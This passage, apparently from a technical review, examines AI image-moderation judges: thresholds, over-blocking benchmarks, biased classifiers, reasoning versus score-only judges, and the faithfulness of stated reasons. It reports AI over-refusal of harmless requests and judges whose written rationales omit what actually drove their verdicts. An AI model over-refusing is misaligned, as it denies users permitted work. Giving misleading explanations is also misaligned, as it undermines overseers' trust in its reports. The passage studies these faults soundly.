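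There would be a shortcut if the scores were calibrated. The operator could withhold an image whenever the probability of a violation exceeded

$$\frac{\text{harm of withholding a permitted image}}{\text{harm of withholding a permitted image} + \text{harm of showing a violating one}}$$

which is 1 in 2 for the swimwear and about 1 in 10,000 for the abuse material. The judge in the table isn't calibrated. At a threshold of 0.9 only 700 of the 1,200 images it withholds are violating, so its operator has to count mistakes on labeled images.

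Written policies can reflect the same difference. Song and colleagues include a policy for museum websites that blocks sexualization of minors without exception, allows nudity in classical art, and blocks bikinis as out of place. Another operator might reverse the last two rules but would be very unlikely to reverse the first.

Withholding a harmless picture is a nuisance, but reporting its creator to the authorities could be devastating. OpenAI checks uploads against known abuse images, and it reports users and bans their accounts after a confirmed match. It also uses a classifier to look for new abuse material. Accusing someone on the basis of a classifier's result may require much stronger evidence than withholding a picture does.

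Discourse, which makes software for online forums, describes in its documentation an image detector with separate thresholds for drawings, hentai, porn and "sexy" pictures. Administrators can have it flag posts automatically or only store the results. Only storing the results is an easy way to find out how many harmless pictures a threshold would catch before it affects anyone.

#### A classifier tuned to say "child"

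According to OpenAI's 2025 system card, users could not edit photographs of children at launch, so OpenAI built a classifier to sort uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, adult and child. OpenAI deliberately tuned the classifier to err toward blocking edits by labeling ambiguous cases "child".

On a test of almost 4,000 images, the classifier recognized 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic children but only 77.6% of the 919 adults. Its precision for "child" was 80%, which implies about 270 wrong "child" labels. At most 206 of those could have been for adults, so about 60 were probably for drawings and other pictures without a photorealistic person.

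Children outnumbered adults in this test. If only one in ten uploaded photographs of people showed a child, and the classifier labeled as children all the adults it failed to recognize as adults, only about a third of its "child" labels would be right. OpenAI acknowledges that the errors may fall on younger-looking adults, some of whom would have been unable to edit pictures of themselves. This many mistakes may well be acceptable for photographs of children, but it would be too many for most other categories. The classifier checks uploads, so its figures are not error rates for the judge that checks finished pictures.

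#### Thresholds that move by accident

An operator can also make a model more cautious without meaning to. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested what happened when 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful written requests came with a blank image. These are three of the models:

| Model | Harmless requests refused: text only | Harmless: with blank image | Harmful requests refused: text only | Harmful: with blank image |
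|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |

All three models refused more requests of every kind when a blank image was attached, as if their threshold for refusing had dropped. Images may not be the only cause, because Gemma refused even more harmless requests (29.6%) when given filler text instead. The models were answering users rather than judging images, but an operator who tunes a judge's prompt on text alone should expect its false-positive rate to change once images are added.

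More training can have a similar effect. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) describes PerceptGuard, a judge for text, images, audio and video, and adds its training objectives one at a time. On 14,000 assistant responses to image-and-text requests, the first two additions cut missed violations from 1,335 to 425 but raised false positives from 3,132 to 5,279.

### Tests of over-blocking

Most test sets focus on harmful material. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead contains 4,600 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as one for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the game Minecraft.

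A Gemini model converted existing harmless questions into image prompts, wrote the prompts on violence and discrimination from scratch, and removed any that seemed harmful. People checked 100 prompts from each of nine categories and agreed with Gemini that at least 92% of those it had passed were harmless. The team then kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than the results show.

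The team ran a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful counterparts through five systems:

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with an added image checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL-E 3, through OpenAI's developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |

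Across systems and groups of categories, greater safety generally went with more over-blocking (rank correlation 0.898). The trade-off isn't fixed, though. DALL-E 3, accessed through the developer interface, refused harmful prompts more often than Imagen 3 and harmless prompts less often.

FLUX1.1-Pro and Stable Diffusion are the most relevant here because, according to Cheng and colleagues, both relied on checking the finished picture. Stable Diffusion's checker blocked almost no prompts, harmful or harmless. FLUX, which they set to its lowest safety tolerance, blocked 97.0% of the harmful prompts about violence but also 86.5% of the harmless ones. For illegal activities, it blocked 72.5% of the harmless prompts and only 58.4% of the harmful ones.

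Some of FLUX's blocks may have been correct because the image violated policy, but that can't explain many of them. Stable Diffusion produced images for almost all of the harmless prompts about violence, and three vision-language models, by majority vote, judged only 6% of those images harmful.

These systems are old, and current generators may behave very differently. Newer tests of judges on harmless material show that results depend heavily on which pictures are used. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, tested NVIDIA's judge on exam questions with figures, scanned documents and school science diagrams. It flagged an average of 3.0% of them, compared with 2.6% for Llama Guard 4. Documents were flagged most often, perhaps because forms resemble private records.

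*Multi2AV-Safety* gave the same NVIDIA judge 428 harmless pairs of images and text in which one part could look unsafe alone. Its false-positive rate was 78%:

| Judge | False-positive rate on 428 harmless pairs |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 78.3% |
| SingGuard-4B | 68.2% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-3B | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni (general model) | 65.0% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 56.1% |
| PerceptGuard | 42.5% |

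PerceptGuard's developers ran this comparison, but even their own judge flagged more than 40% of harmless pairs. They also built a second set of 550 harmless combinations by removing the harmful parts from unsafe requests. On that set, PerceptGuard flagged 8.5% and GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 24.0%.

The false-positive rate of NVIDIA's judge depends on the pictures; it was 3% on the documents and diagrams and 78% on the difficult pairs. An operator needs a rate for pictures like those its own users make, which would include many easy cases and a few hard ones. If 99% of permitted pictures resembled the documents and diagrams and 1% resembled the difficult pairs, the overall rate would be about 3.8%, and about a fifth of the false positives would come from that 1%.

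### Uneven errors

An acceptable average rate of wrongly withheld images can hide a high rate for one group of people. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three older classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's safety checker, on photographs that were all safe.

The classifier that LAION released with its image collection wrongly flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people. On a collection of web photographs with people in them, it flagged 7.5%, so it seems to have associated people in general with sexual content.

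All three classifiers flagged women more often than men. For LAION's classifier on the web photographs, the gap was 17.9 percentage points. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera, and many of the few flagged men looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. Maps of which pixels influenced the decision often highlighted women's faces. The classifiers also made more mistakes on people with lighter skin and on younger people.

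It is risky to assume that vision-language models share these exact biases, or that they have none, because there seem to be few comparable audits of modern image judges by gender or skin tone. More recent work mostly measures refusals by whole products, which may or may not come from the image judge.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked GPT and Gemini image models to transform photographs of people to show various identities, repeating each request five times. GPT refused more often when the request included "gay" than when it included "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or White ones. It also sometimes refused a request on one run and accepted it on the next. Gemini refused less often and more consistently. The reasons a company might have for refusing all such transformations would not explain why the refusal rate depends on the identity.

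Subject matter and region can also affect how often a generator returns no image. *CuRe* (2025), a test of how well generators depict different cultures, got a picture from DALL-E 3 for 98% of its food prompts, 79% of its art prompts and only 34% of its prompts about people. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced pictures for at least 95% of prompts in every category. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that DALL-E 3's refusals were concentrated in politics and more common for non-Western settings. OpenAI's newer GPT-Image refused fewer prompts, at most 20% in any category, and showed no major regional skew. Imagen 3 refused none.

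#### Art, bodies and the rule itself

Nude art is difficult for both classifiers and policies. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) found that three older classifiers treated artistic nudes differently depending on gender and style. A vision-language model can identify the medium and still ignore it. In a sample verdict from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), the model describes a generated picture as a white female statue, then rules that its visible breasts and buttocks violate the nudity policy.

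That verdict would be a false positive under the museum policy but correct under a policy that bans all nudity. If there is a mistake, it may be in the rule. In *Exposed or Erased* (Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver, 2024), 14 artists who had been censored on social platforms described the professional, emotional and financial effects. Those effects would be much the same whether the classifier or the rule was at fault.

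Rules can also treat people differently by design. The nudity policy that Majumdar and colleagues used has a section on "Female and Transgender Nudity", which covers visible female nipples. One rule in CLUE's policy applies only to women's chests. A judge that followed either rule perfectly would withhold more pictures of women than of men, but an audit based on the same rule would count those decisions as correct.

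An operator can look for both problems by comparing pairs of pictures that differ only in the person's gender or skin tone. If the rule permits both pictures but the judge withholds one, the error is in the judge. If the rule itself treats them differently, retraining the judge will not help. Detecting small differences requires a large test, with roughly 2,300 permitted pictures from each group needed for a good chance of detecting a false-positive rate of 2% in one group and 1% in the other.

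### Alternatives to withholding

A false positive does less harm if the product takes a milder step than blocking the image. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), for example, describes Bluesky's separate labels for hiding a post, attaching a warning or taking it down.

Blurring an image or covering it with a warning suits gore and nudity, where the main harm is seeing something unwelcome. If a model wrongly flagged a painting of a field hospital, the user could still see it with one extra click. This approach doesn't prevent the harm from a forged certificate or instructions for a weapon, and it is entirely unsuitable for child sexual abuse material.

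When the judge withholds an image, the system can generate another, which may leave out whatever the judge flagged. But if the user's request caused the problem, the new image may well violate the policy too, and the judge may miss it. If every attempt violates the policy and the judge has 87.3% recall with independent errors, the chance that a violating image gets through rises from 13% on one attempt to 24% over two.

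Rewording the prompt before trying again is more effective but may change what the user asked for. When Cheng and colleagues had a model reword harmless prompts about illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the new prompts kept the original meaning. FLUX still refused 46% of the reworded prompts.

**A slower judge can recheck the withheld images.** In the opening example, the first judge withholds 10,863 of a million images. At 22 seconds per image, CLUE would take about 66 hours of GPU time to recheck those, compared with about 6,100 hours to judge all million. Suppose the second judge releases 80% of the permitted images it rechecks and, by mistake, 5% of the violating ones. The product would then withhold 1,998 permitted images instead of 9,990, but recall would fall from 87.3% to 82.9%. The benefit would be smaller if both judges tended to misread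 the same images.

Singh and colleagues suggest something related for NVIDIA's judge, with quick labels for live traffic and written reasoning for audits and policy review.

**Human reviewers** can consider context that a judge misses, but at ten seconds per picture, they would need 30 hours to review those 10,863 images. At OpenAI's four billion images a week, the same rates would require about 3,000 full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time looking at strangers' harmless pictures. Review is more practical if people check only the pictures that users appeal, plus a small random sample of the rest. The sample is needed because many users whose pictures are withheld will not appeal.

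## Whether written reasoning improves the verdict

Writing out its reasons before each verdict makes a judge much slower, and it did not improve accuracy in the best-controlled experiment so far, which used text rather than images. The evidence on images is more mixed, and most of it comes from comparing models that also differ in other ways.

### The case for reasoning first

Suppose a policy forbids gratuitous gore but allows blood in historical scenes, unless the picture mocks the wounded. To judge a painting of a field hospital, a model has to decide whether the scene is historical, whether the gore is gratuitous and whether the picture mocks the wounded, then combine the answers correctly. A model that must answer "Yes" or "No" immediately has to do all this in one pass through the network, whereas one that writes its reasons first can settle one condition at a time, because each sentence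 becomes part of the input for the next.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) replies that most moderation is a short labeling decision, whereas chain of thought has mainly helped with mathematics and symbolic problems. Na still expects reasoning to help when a policy has several steps or interacting rules. The disagreement is therefore about how many real cases resemble the painting.

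### How GuardReasoner-VL learns to reason

In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters to reason before ruling. Each judge decides whether a user's request is harmful and whether an AI assistant's reply is. The request can be text, an image, or both.

The training set has about 123,000 examples, of which 13,000 are images alone and 46,000 combine an image with text. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, averaging about five steps per example. The team gave it the correct verdicts and told it to reach them without revealing that it had them. GPT-4o was therefore justifying known answers, and a model trained on this text could learn to justify its own first impression.

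After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, the team used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same example. They ran the model four times on each example and kept those it got wrong every time. They also combined some examples in pairs, merging the images and labeling the result harmful if either part was. This trains the judge to find one harmful element in mostly harmless material.

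The reward depends on the length of the reasoning:

$$r = \frac{s - 1}{\min(\ell, \beta)^2}$$

Here *s* is the share of the two verdicts that are right, *ℓ* is the length of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* is a cap. If both verdicts are right, the reward is 0, the maximum, at any length. If both are wrong and *β* is 1, reasoning of length 0.5 earns −4 and reasoning of length 1 earns −1. Longer reasoning therefore reduces the penalty for a mistake, which encourages the judge to write more about examples that are difficult for it. An "Eco" version sets *β* to 1/6, so reasoning longer than 1/6 doesn't reduce the penalty further.

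The 7-billion-parameter judge had an average F1 of 78.3, 19 points ahead of the next best system, the untrained Qwen model it started from. The lead therefore measures the effect of the whole training program, including 123,000 labeled examples. On HarmImageTest, whose images came from the same collections as the training images, F1 rose from 44 to 71.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the same examples without the reasoning. They report that the model trained with reasoning did better, but they show the scores only in a bar chart without exact figures.

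The Eco version provides some indirect evidence. At 7 billion parameters, it wrote 14% less than the standard judge and had nearly the same average F1 on text requests, but its F1 on HarmImageTest was 64.8, compared with 70.8 for the standard judge. Longer reasoning may help more with images, but the two judges were trained separately, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Training data may matter more than written reasoning or its length. Zhu and colleagues report an F1 of 92.4 on image requests for GuardReasoner-Omni, compared with 76.1 on the same tests for its predecessor, GuardReasoner-VL. Both models reason before giving a verdict, and the newer one uses fewer words. However, GuardReasoner-Omni's training data drew on four of the five collections used in those tests.

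### ResponseGuard, a judge that returns only a score

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, took GuardReasoner-VL's training examples, removed the reasoning and trained a 2-billion-parameter judge called ResponseGuard on the rest. It writes nothing, and each verdict takes a single pass:

1. The model processes the request, the assistant's reply and any image together. The vector at the last token serves as a summary of all of them.
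2. The judge compares this vector with six reference vectors that it learned in training, two for safe content and four for harmful content.
3. It combines the similarities within each group into one number, *z*.
4. It converts the difference between the two numbers into a probability of harm, *p*.

The formulas for the last two steps are:

$$z = \ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{c_k/0.2}\right) \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{harm}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

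*K* is the number of reference vectors in the group, and *cₖ* is the similarity to each one, from −1 to 1. The closest vector in each group counts most. Suppose the similarities are 0.3 and 0.1 for the safe vectors, and 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for the harmful ones. Then *z* is 1.12 for "safe" and 1.85 for "harmful", and the probability of harm is 0.67.

Na compared ResponseGuard with the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL using F1, which is high only when precision and recall both are. The averages below give larger tests more weight:

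| What the judge assesses | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in text-only conversations | 79.71 | 78.83 |
| Replies about images | 71.60 | 71.19 |
| **All replies** | **77.31** | **76.56** |
| Text requests | 77.76 | 78.74 |
| Requests with an image and text | 82.41 | 86.47 |
| Images alone | 65.52 | 70.93 |
| **All requests** | **75.91** | **78.71** |

The two judges were about equal on replies, with ResponseGuard ahead by less than a point. The 7-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL, which Na left out of the comparison, scored slightly higher than both, at 77.58.

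The reasoning judge did better on requests, and about four-fifths of its lead came from the two tests with images. Its 5-point lead on images alone matters most here because that test is closest to an image judge's task. But a change of test setup can produce a difference that large. SafeAtlas-VL reports an F1 of 62 for the 7-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL on this test, while Liu and colleagues reported 71.

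The difference in speed is much clearer. On the same GPU, GuardReasoner-VL wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took a median of 10.1 seconds, while ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds. An image adds 88 milliseconds, which brings ResponseGuard to about 0.16 seconds. With a generator as fast as Images 2.6, a ten-second check could more than double the wait, while the user would barely notice 0.16 seconds. Faster hardware would help the reasoning judge, but it would still be slower than ResponseGuard on the same hardware because it writes hundreds of tokens and ResponseGuard writes none.

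Na wanted this speed mainly to check a reply after every sentence and stop it as soon as it becomes harmful. ResponseGuard interrupted 95% of harmful replies before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. A finished picture needs only one check, so speed matters less, but a false-positive rate that high would be unacceptable in an image product.

### Whether the reasoning changes the verdict

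If a judge's verdict depends on its reasoning, different reasoning should sometimes lead to a different verdict. Na had GuardReasoner-VL write five sets of reasons for each case, with some randomness in the choice of words. Two sets led to different verdicts in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Longer reasoning was no more likely to be right (the correlation between length and correctness was −0.03).

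Na concludes that the judge has largely settled on a verdict before it writes anything. These results fit that explanation but don't prove it. The judge could reach the same verdict each time and still need the reasoning to get there, just as someone who adds up a bill twice should get the same total but still has to do the addition. Harder cases may also lead to longer reasoning, which could hide any benefit from the extra length.

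The earlier study of text judges is more convincing because it changed only the reasoning. Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on 127,465 conversations either to write reasons and then a verdict or to give only the verdict. Averaged over three training runs, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. A smaller model of a different design did 7 points worse with reasoning, though Na suspects this model had particular trouble generating verdicts after long text.

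Na also tried to detect a text judge's verdict from its internal activity while it was writing its reasoning. A simple classifier's average confidence in "harmful" was 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found that a model's confidence can change a great deal as it reasons. They interrupted models after each token of reasoning and measured the probability of an "unsafe" verdict. For one safe message, it rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over the safe messages that models wrongly flagged, it climbed steadily as the reasoning went on. These mistakes alone can't show how often reasoning helps, because the probability may climb in the same way for messages that really are unsafe. They do show that reasoning can lead a judge to a false positive that it would have avoided by answering immediately.

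#### What the judge gets from the picture

Reasoning can't make up for a detail the model never recognized. Na measured how GuardReasoner-VL distributes its attention, the weights that control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. When the judge gave its verdict, about 6% of the attention fell on image tokens, compared with 47% under an even spread. This low share may not mean that the judge neglected the image, since it may already have described the image in its reasons and be using that description.

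Two other measurements suggest a problem with perception. Na fitted a simple classifier to GuardReasoner-VL's internal activity at the moment of the verdict. Given one harmful and one harmless case, the classifier ranked the harmful one higher about 91% of the time for text but only 75% for images. ResponseGuard's precision averaged 81.7% on text tests and 67.7% on tests with images, so about a third of its flags on the image tests were wrong. Its recall fell less, from 87.1% to 81.9%. Precision depends on the share of harmful cases in a test, so some of its drop could come from a different share in the image tests.

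Na suspects the vision encoders, which, according to the paper, neither judge's training changed. Na did not retrain an encoder to test this hypothesis, and adding a trainable visual component to ResponseGuard did not improve the overall score.

Letting a model re-examine the image may improve its verdict more than letting it write longer reasoning. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models that can crop or rotate a picture while they reason. One, Thyme, was 7 to 14 points more accurate on four sets of memes than a model that reasoned only in words. Thyme's training may explain part of that gain, and its descriptions of the memes were not consistently more accurate.

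### Scores stuck near 0 or 1

Reasoning can also take away the operator's control over false positives. Suppose two judges each score 100 violating images and 1,000 permitted ones:

| Score | Judge A: violating | Judge A: permitted | Judge B: violating | Judge B: permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 90 | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 950 | 15 | 940 |

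At a threshold of 0.5, judge A is better. It catches 90 violating images and wrongly withholds 50 permitted ones, while judge B catches 85 and wrongly withholds 60. But suppose the operator can accept a false-positive rate of only 1%, or 10 permitted images. With judge B, the operator can raise the threshold to 0.9 and still catch 45 violating images. If judge A gives all 140 of its flagged images a score of 1, no threshold can separate the violating images from the permitted ones. The operator could only withhold a random fifth of the flagged images, which would catch about 18 violating ones.

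Two scores that both round to 1 may still differ in a later decimal place. The operator can use that difference only if violating images tend to score higher, and they don't if the judge's scores are just as close to 1 when it is wrong as when it is right.

GuardReasoner-VL behaves much like judge A. Na found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. ResponseGuard's scores are more spread out and fairly well calibrated. When Na grouped its predictions by confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.3 percentage points, and a single adjustment reduced it to 1.5. The paper doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at a 1% false-positive rate, so we can't tell how much better it would do there. In Na's text study, a small judge that returned only labels kept 44.8% recall at that rate, compared with 10.1%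 for a reasoning judge.

Chegini and colleagues found the same pattern across a wider range of models. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to detect unsafe text. When it reasoned first and used the ordinary threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe text but also flagged 15.3% of safe text. With stricter limits on false positives, its recall fell sharply:

| False-positive rate | Recall with reasoning |
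|---|---|
| 5% | 46.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 13.8% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the judge's recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although overall accuracy was higher with reasoning. If a million items included 1,000 violations, the judge would catch about 400 without reasoning and 138 with it. In either case, it would wrongly withhold about 10,000 permitted items.

Asking QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 gave lower recall than using the probabilities of its answer tokens. At a 1% false-positive rate, average recall from stated confidence was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, compared with 16.8% and 30.6% from token probabilities. The stated numbers may be too coarse, because a model that often gives the same few values produces many tied scores.

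Chegini and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one set of user messages. Averaging the scores from running with and without reasoning worked well on a different task, checking whether an answer agrees with its source. On questions about Covid research, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. So reasoning doesn't always do worse at strict settings, and in this case it produced few false positives to begin with. Averaging requires running every case with reasoning, which is slower.

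### How far this applies to finished images

ResponseGuard's results cover one family of reasoning judges and one set of tests. The two judges were also built on different models, GuardReasoner-VL on Qwen2.5-VL and ResponseGuard on a newer Qwen model designed to turn text and images into vectors for search. The results therefore don't show whether adding reasoning would improve ResponseGuard or whether removing it would hurt GuardReasoner-VL.

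ResponseGuard did slightly better on the reply tests, where the judge assesses text. A harmful reply usually contains harmful words, even when the conversation is about a picture. An image judge has to find the violation in the picture itself, and both judges did worst at this.

Neither judge receives a written policy, so the comparison doesn't test the strongest argument for reasoning. Both learned what counts as "harmful" from labels. An operator who wanted to allow the field hospital painting but forbid a similar one that mocks the wounded would have to retrain ResponseGuard. However, ShieldGemma 2 scores each image against a written rule, so a judge can produce scores without having a fixed policy.

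The experiment by Wu and colleagues at Meta is closer to an image judge's task. Their supervised judge did better on single images, while the judge trained to reason through reinforcement learning did far better when the question changed to comparing two images. Reasoning may therefore help more with unfamiliar questions, but the difference in training method could also explain both results.

### A fast score first, reasoning for unclear images

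These results suggest giving every image a fast score and using a reasoning judge only when the score is unclear. CLUE already does something similar, using written reasoning only for conditions that its scores can't settle.

Reasoning about only some images could save a lot of computing time. At 0.16 seconds per image, a fast judge would take about 43 hours to check a million images on one GPU. Referring 2% of them to a judge that takes ten seconds per image would add about 56 hours, while reasoning about every image would take about 2,800 hours. Most users would notice no delay, and one in fifty would wait ten seconds longer.

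Referring uncertain cases to a second judge works only if the fast judge has low confidence in the verdicts it gets wrong. ResponseGuard's confidence helps identify its errors. When Na set aside the half of cases with the lowest confidence, the error rate fell from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the rest. The error rate among the cases set aside must have been about 29%, which leaves many errors for a second judge to correct. On cases with images, however, the error rate was still 8.4% after the least confident ones were removed, and a second judge would never receive a violating image that the first one confidently passed.

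The design also depends on the reasoning judge doing better on the referred cases, and Na did not test that. The most direct test used video. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLens*, built a fast classifier that sorts videos into six harmful categories and "safe". If its confidence is below 0.9, a 2-billion-parameter model reasons about the video before giving a verdict. These are the results on 535 AI-generated videos, with accuracy averaged over the seven categories:

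| | Fast classifier | Reasoning for every video | Reasoning for unclear videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 73.1% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Safe videos wrongly flagged | 12.4% | 21.6% | 20.5% |
| Time per video | 0.04 s | 5.02 s | 1.76 s |

Reasoning about only the unclear videos was as accurate as reasoning about all of them and took about a third of the time. But it wrongly flagged about 12 more of the 145 safe videos than the fast classifier did. The exact size of that increase is uncertain because the sample is small. Safe videos made up only 27% of this test, so in a product where nearly everything is permitted, adding the reasoning stage would probably make overall accuracy worse.

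The benefit also varied by category. Accuracy rose from 52% to 76% on misinformation and from 52% to 62% on abuse, but changed by less than two points on sexual content and violence. Some of the improvement may come from the second stage's additional inputs (the fast classifier's scores and written descriptions of the video's frames) rather than from reasoning.

A second stage can judge videos without reasoning in writing. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that TikTok uses on its video traffic. The first stage compares each new video with known high-risk ones and filters out 97.5% of the traffic. A vision-language model then scores the rest from the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". The system uses 1.5% of the compute needed to run that model on everything. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, it acted on 41% more videos and its precision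 improved by 19%. The researchers acknowledge that the first stage can miss violations.

For finished images, there is good evidence for using a fast first stage with a stronger model behind it, but only weak evidence for having the stronger model write out its reasons. An operator can test this with little effort by having people label a sample of unclear images under the product's own policy, then running the second judge on them with reasoning on and off. The fair comparison is recall at the same false-positive rate, because a judge that calls more images "unsafe" when it reasons can catch more violations without being any better at recognizing them.

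## What the stated reasons can be trusted for

A product can show a judge's stated reasons to the user whose image it withheld, a human reviewer can use them to check the verdict, and a developer can read them to find out what caused it. A reason is useful to the user or the reviewer if it is true of the picture and the policy, but it is useful to the developer only if it also describes what led the judge to its verdict.

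Suppose a policy allows blood in historical scenes unless the image mocks the wounded. An image generator produces a field hospital scene in which a surgeon grins and points at a dying soldier. The judge withholds the image and writes that it mocks the wounded. Because this reason is true, the user learns which rule the image broke and a reviewer knows where to look.

A developer then tries two edited versions. The judge still withholds the painting when the surgeon looks serious and the blood stays, but allows it when the surgeon grins and the blood is gone. The verdict evidently depended on the blood, so the judge was right to withhold the original but gave the wrong reason. A developer who had believed that reason would have expected the judge to allow ordinary field hospital paintings.

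### Whether reasons reveal the cause

Researchers have run similar tests on models that judge text. Marioriyad (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, added invented labels, such as an answer's author or date, to the material that six models were judging. The models preferred answers labeled as new or as coming from an expert. Their written rationales almost never mentioned the labels, even when the labels had changed the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier paper by Marioriyad and two colleagues, found the same omission with labels that dated answers to 2025 or 1950.

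There is less evidence on images, but it supports the same conclusion. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) found that vision-language models don't follow the rules they state for themselves, while people do. It also cites research in which models' reasoning rarely mentioned biases from the image, compared with biases from the text. This is a concern for image judges because the misleading detail will often be in the image.

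Training may not correct this. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, blame the problem on reinforcement learning that rewards a model for including visual steps in its reasoning, whether or not those steps are correct. GuardReasoner-Omni's reward also doesn't depend on whether the reasons are true.

LlavaGuard generates its rationale after its rating, so the rationale can't have caused the rating, though it could describe what did. GuardReasoner-VL reasons before it gives a verdict, but generating new reasons rarely changed the verdict.

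Stated reasons can still give a developer a useful lead. QwenGuard's objection to the museum revolver, for example, pointed to a rule from its training data. The developer has to confirm such a lead by changing the picture or the policy and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Right verdicts without the right rule

*RuleSafe-VL* avoids having to grade free-form reasons by testing each step of applying a policy separately. Experts split moderation policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 short rules. The rules cover what the picture or text contains, the setting, such as an audience of children, and purposes that might justify the content.

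The experts also recorded 92 relations between rules. One rule can override another, such as when an exception for raising awareness lifts a ban. A rule can also be a precondition for another, change how strict another is, or apply independently of it.

The test has 2,166 cases, each with an image and some text. The table gives the best score that any of the ten models achieved on each task, next to the average of two human experts on a sample of cases. All scores are macro-F1 except those in the last row, which are the share of cases answered correctly:

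| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules the case meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Work out how the rules relate | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Recognize whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the audience and purpose are known | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Decide correctly for every audience and purpose tested | 35.4% | 84.2% |

The last two rows show that a model can reach a correct verdict without using the rules correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on individual verdicts, 67.1, but it was right in every context for only 34.7% of cases. Suppose a policy allows a photograph of an injury in a medical course but not on a children's site. A model that withholds it in both places gets one verdict right without using the context.

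Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general model, answered "withhold" almost every time. It was right in 100% of the contexts where the content broke the policy but in only 2.3% of those where it didn't, so its correct "withhold" verdicts are no evidence that it understood a rule. The results for InternVL3.5-8B were nearly as uneven, at 99.5% and 22.4%.

Training a model as a judge may improve its recognition of forbidden content without improving its handling of exceptions. LlavaGuard scored 83.7 on rules about content, higher than any other model and 21 points above a general model of the same size. It scored zero on identifying which rules override others, while the general model scored 38.2. Almost all the overrides in the test allowed restricted content when it served a particular purpose. A judge with this weakness could correctly cite the rule on gore but overlook the exception for medical teaching.

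Some of the strongest models also decided cases they should have left open. GPT-5.4 recognized only 14% to 34% of the cases with too little information to decide, depending on the topic, and Gemini 3.1 recognized 4% to 13%. The prompt warned against choosing "underdetermined" too readily, which may explain part of this. Asking models to consider how the conditions interact did not reliably help, and it lowered Claude's score on this task from 58.6 to 54.2. Readers may therefore be unable to tell from a fluent reason that the judge lacked a fact it needed, such as who would see the picture.

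*RuleSafe-VL* does not grade written rationales or count how often a model reaches the right verdict through a wrong step. A review of LlavaGuard's answers gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. Colleagues of its developers accepted 88% of the ratings but only 81% of the rationales, so in at least 7% of cases they accepted the rating but rejected the rationale.

### How a plausible explanation changes a verdict

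A reason can also mislead another model that reads it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Their main test has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 wrongly.

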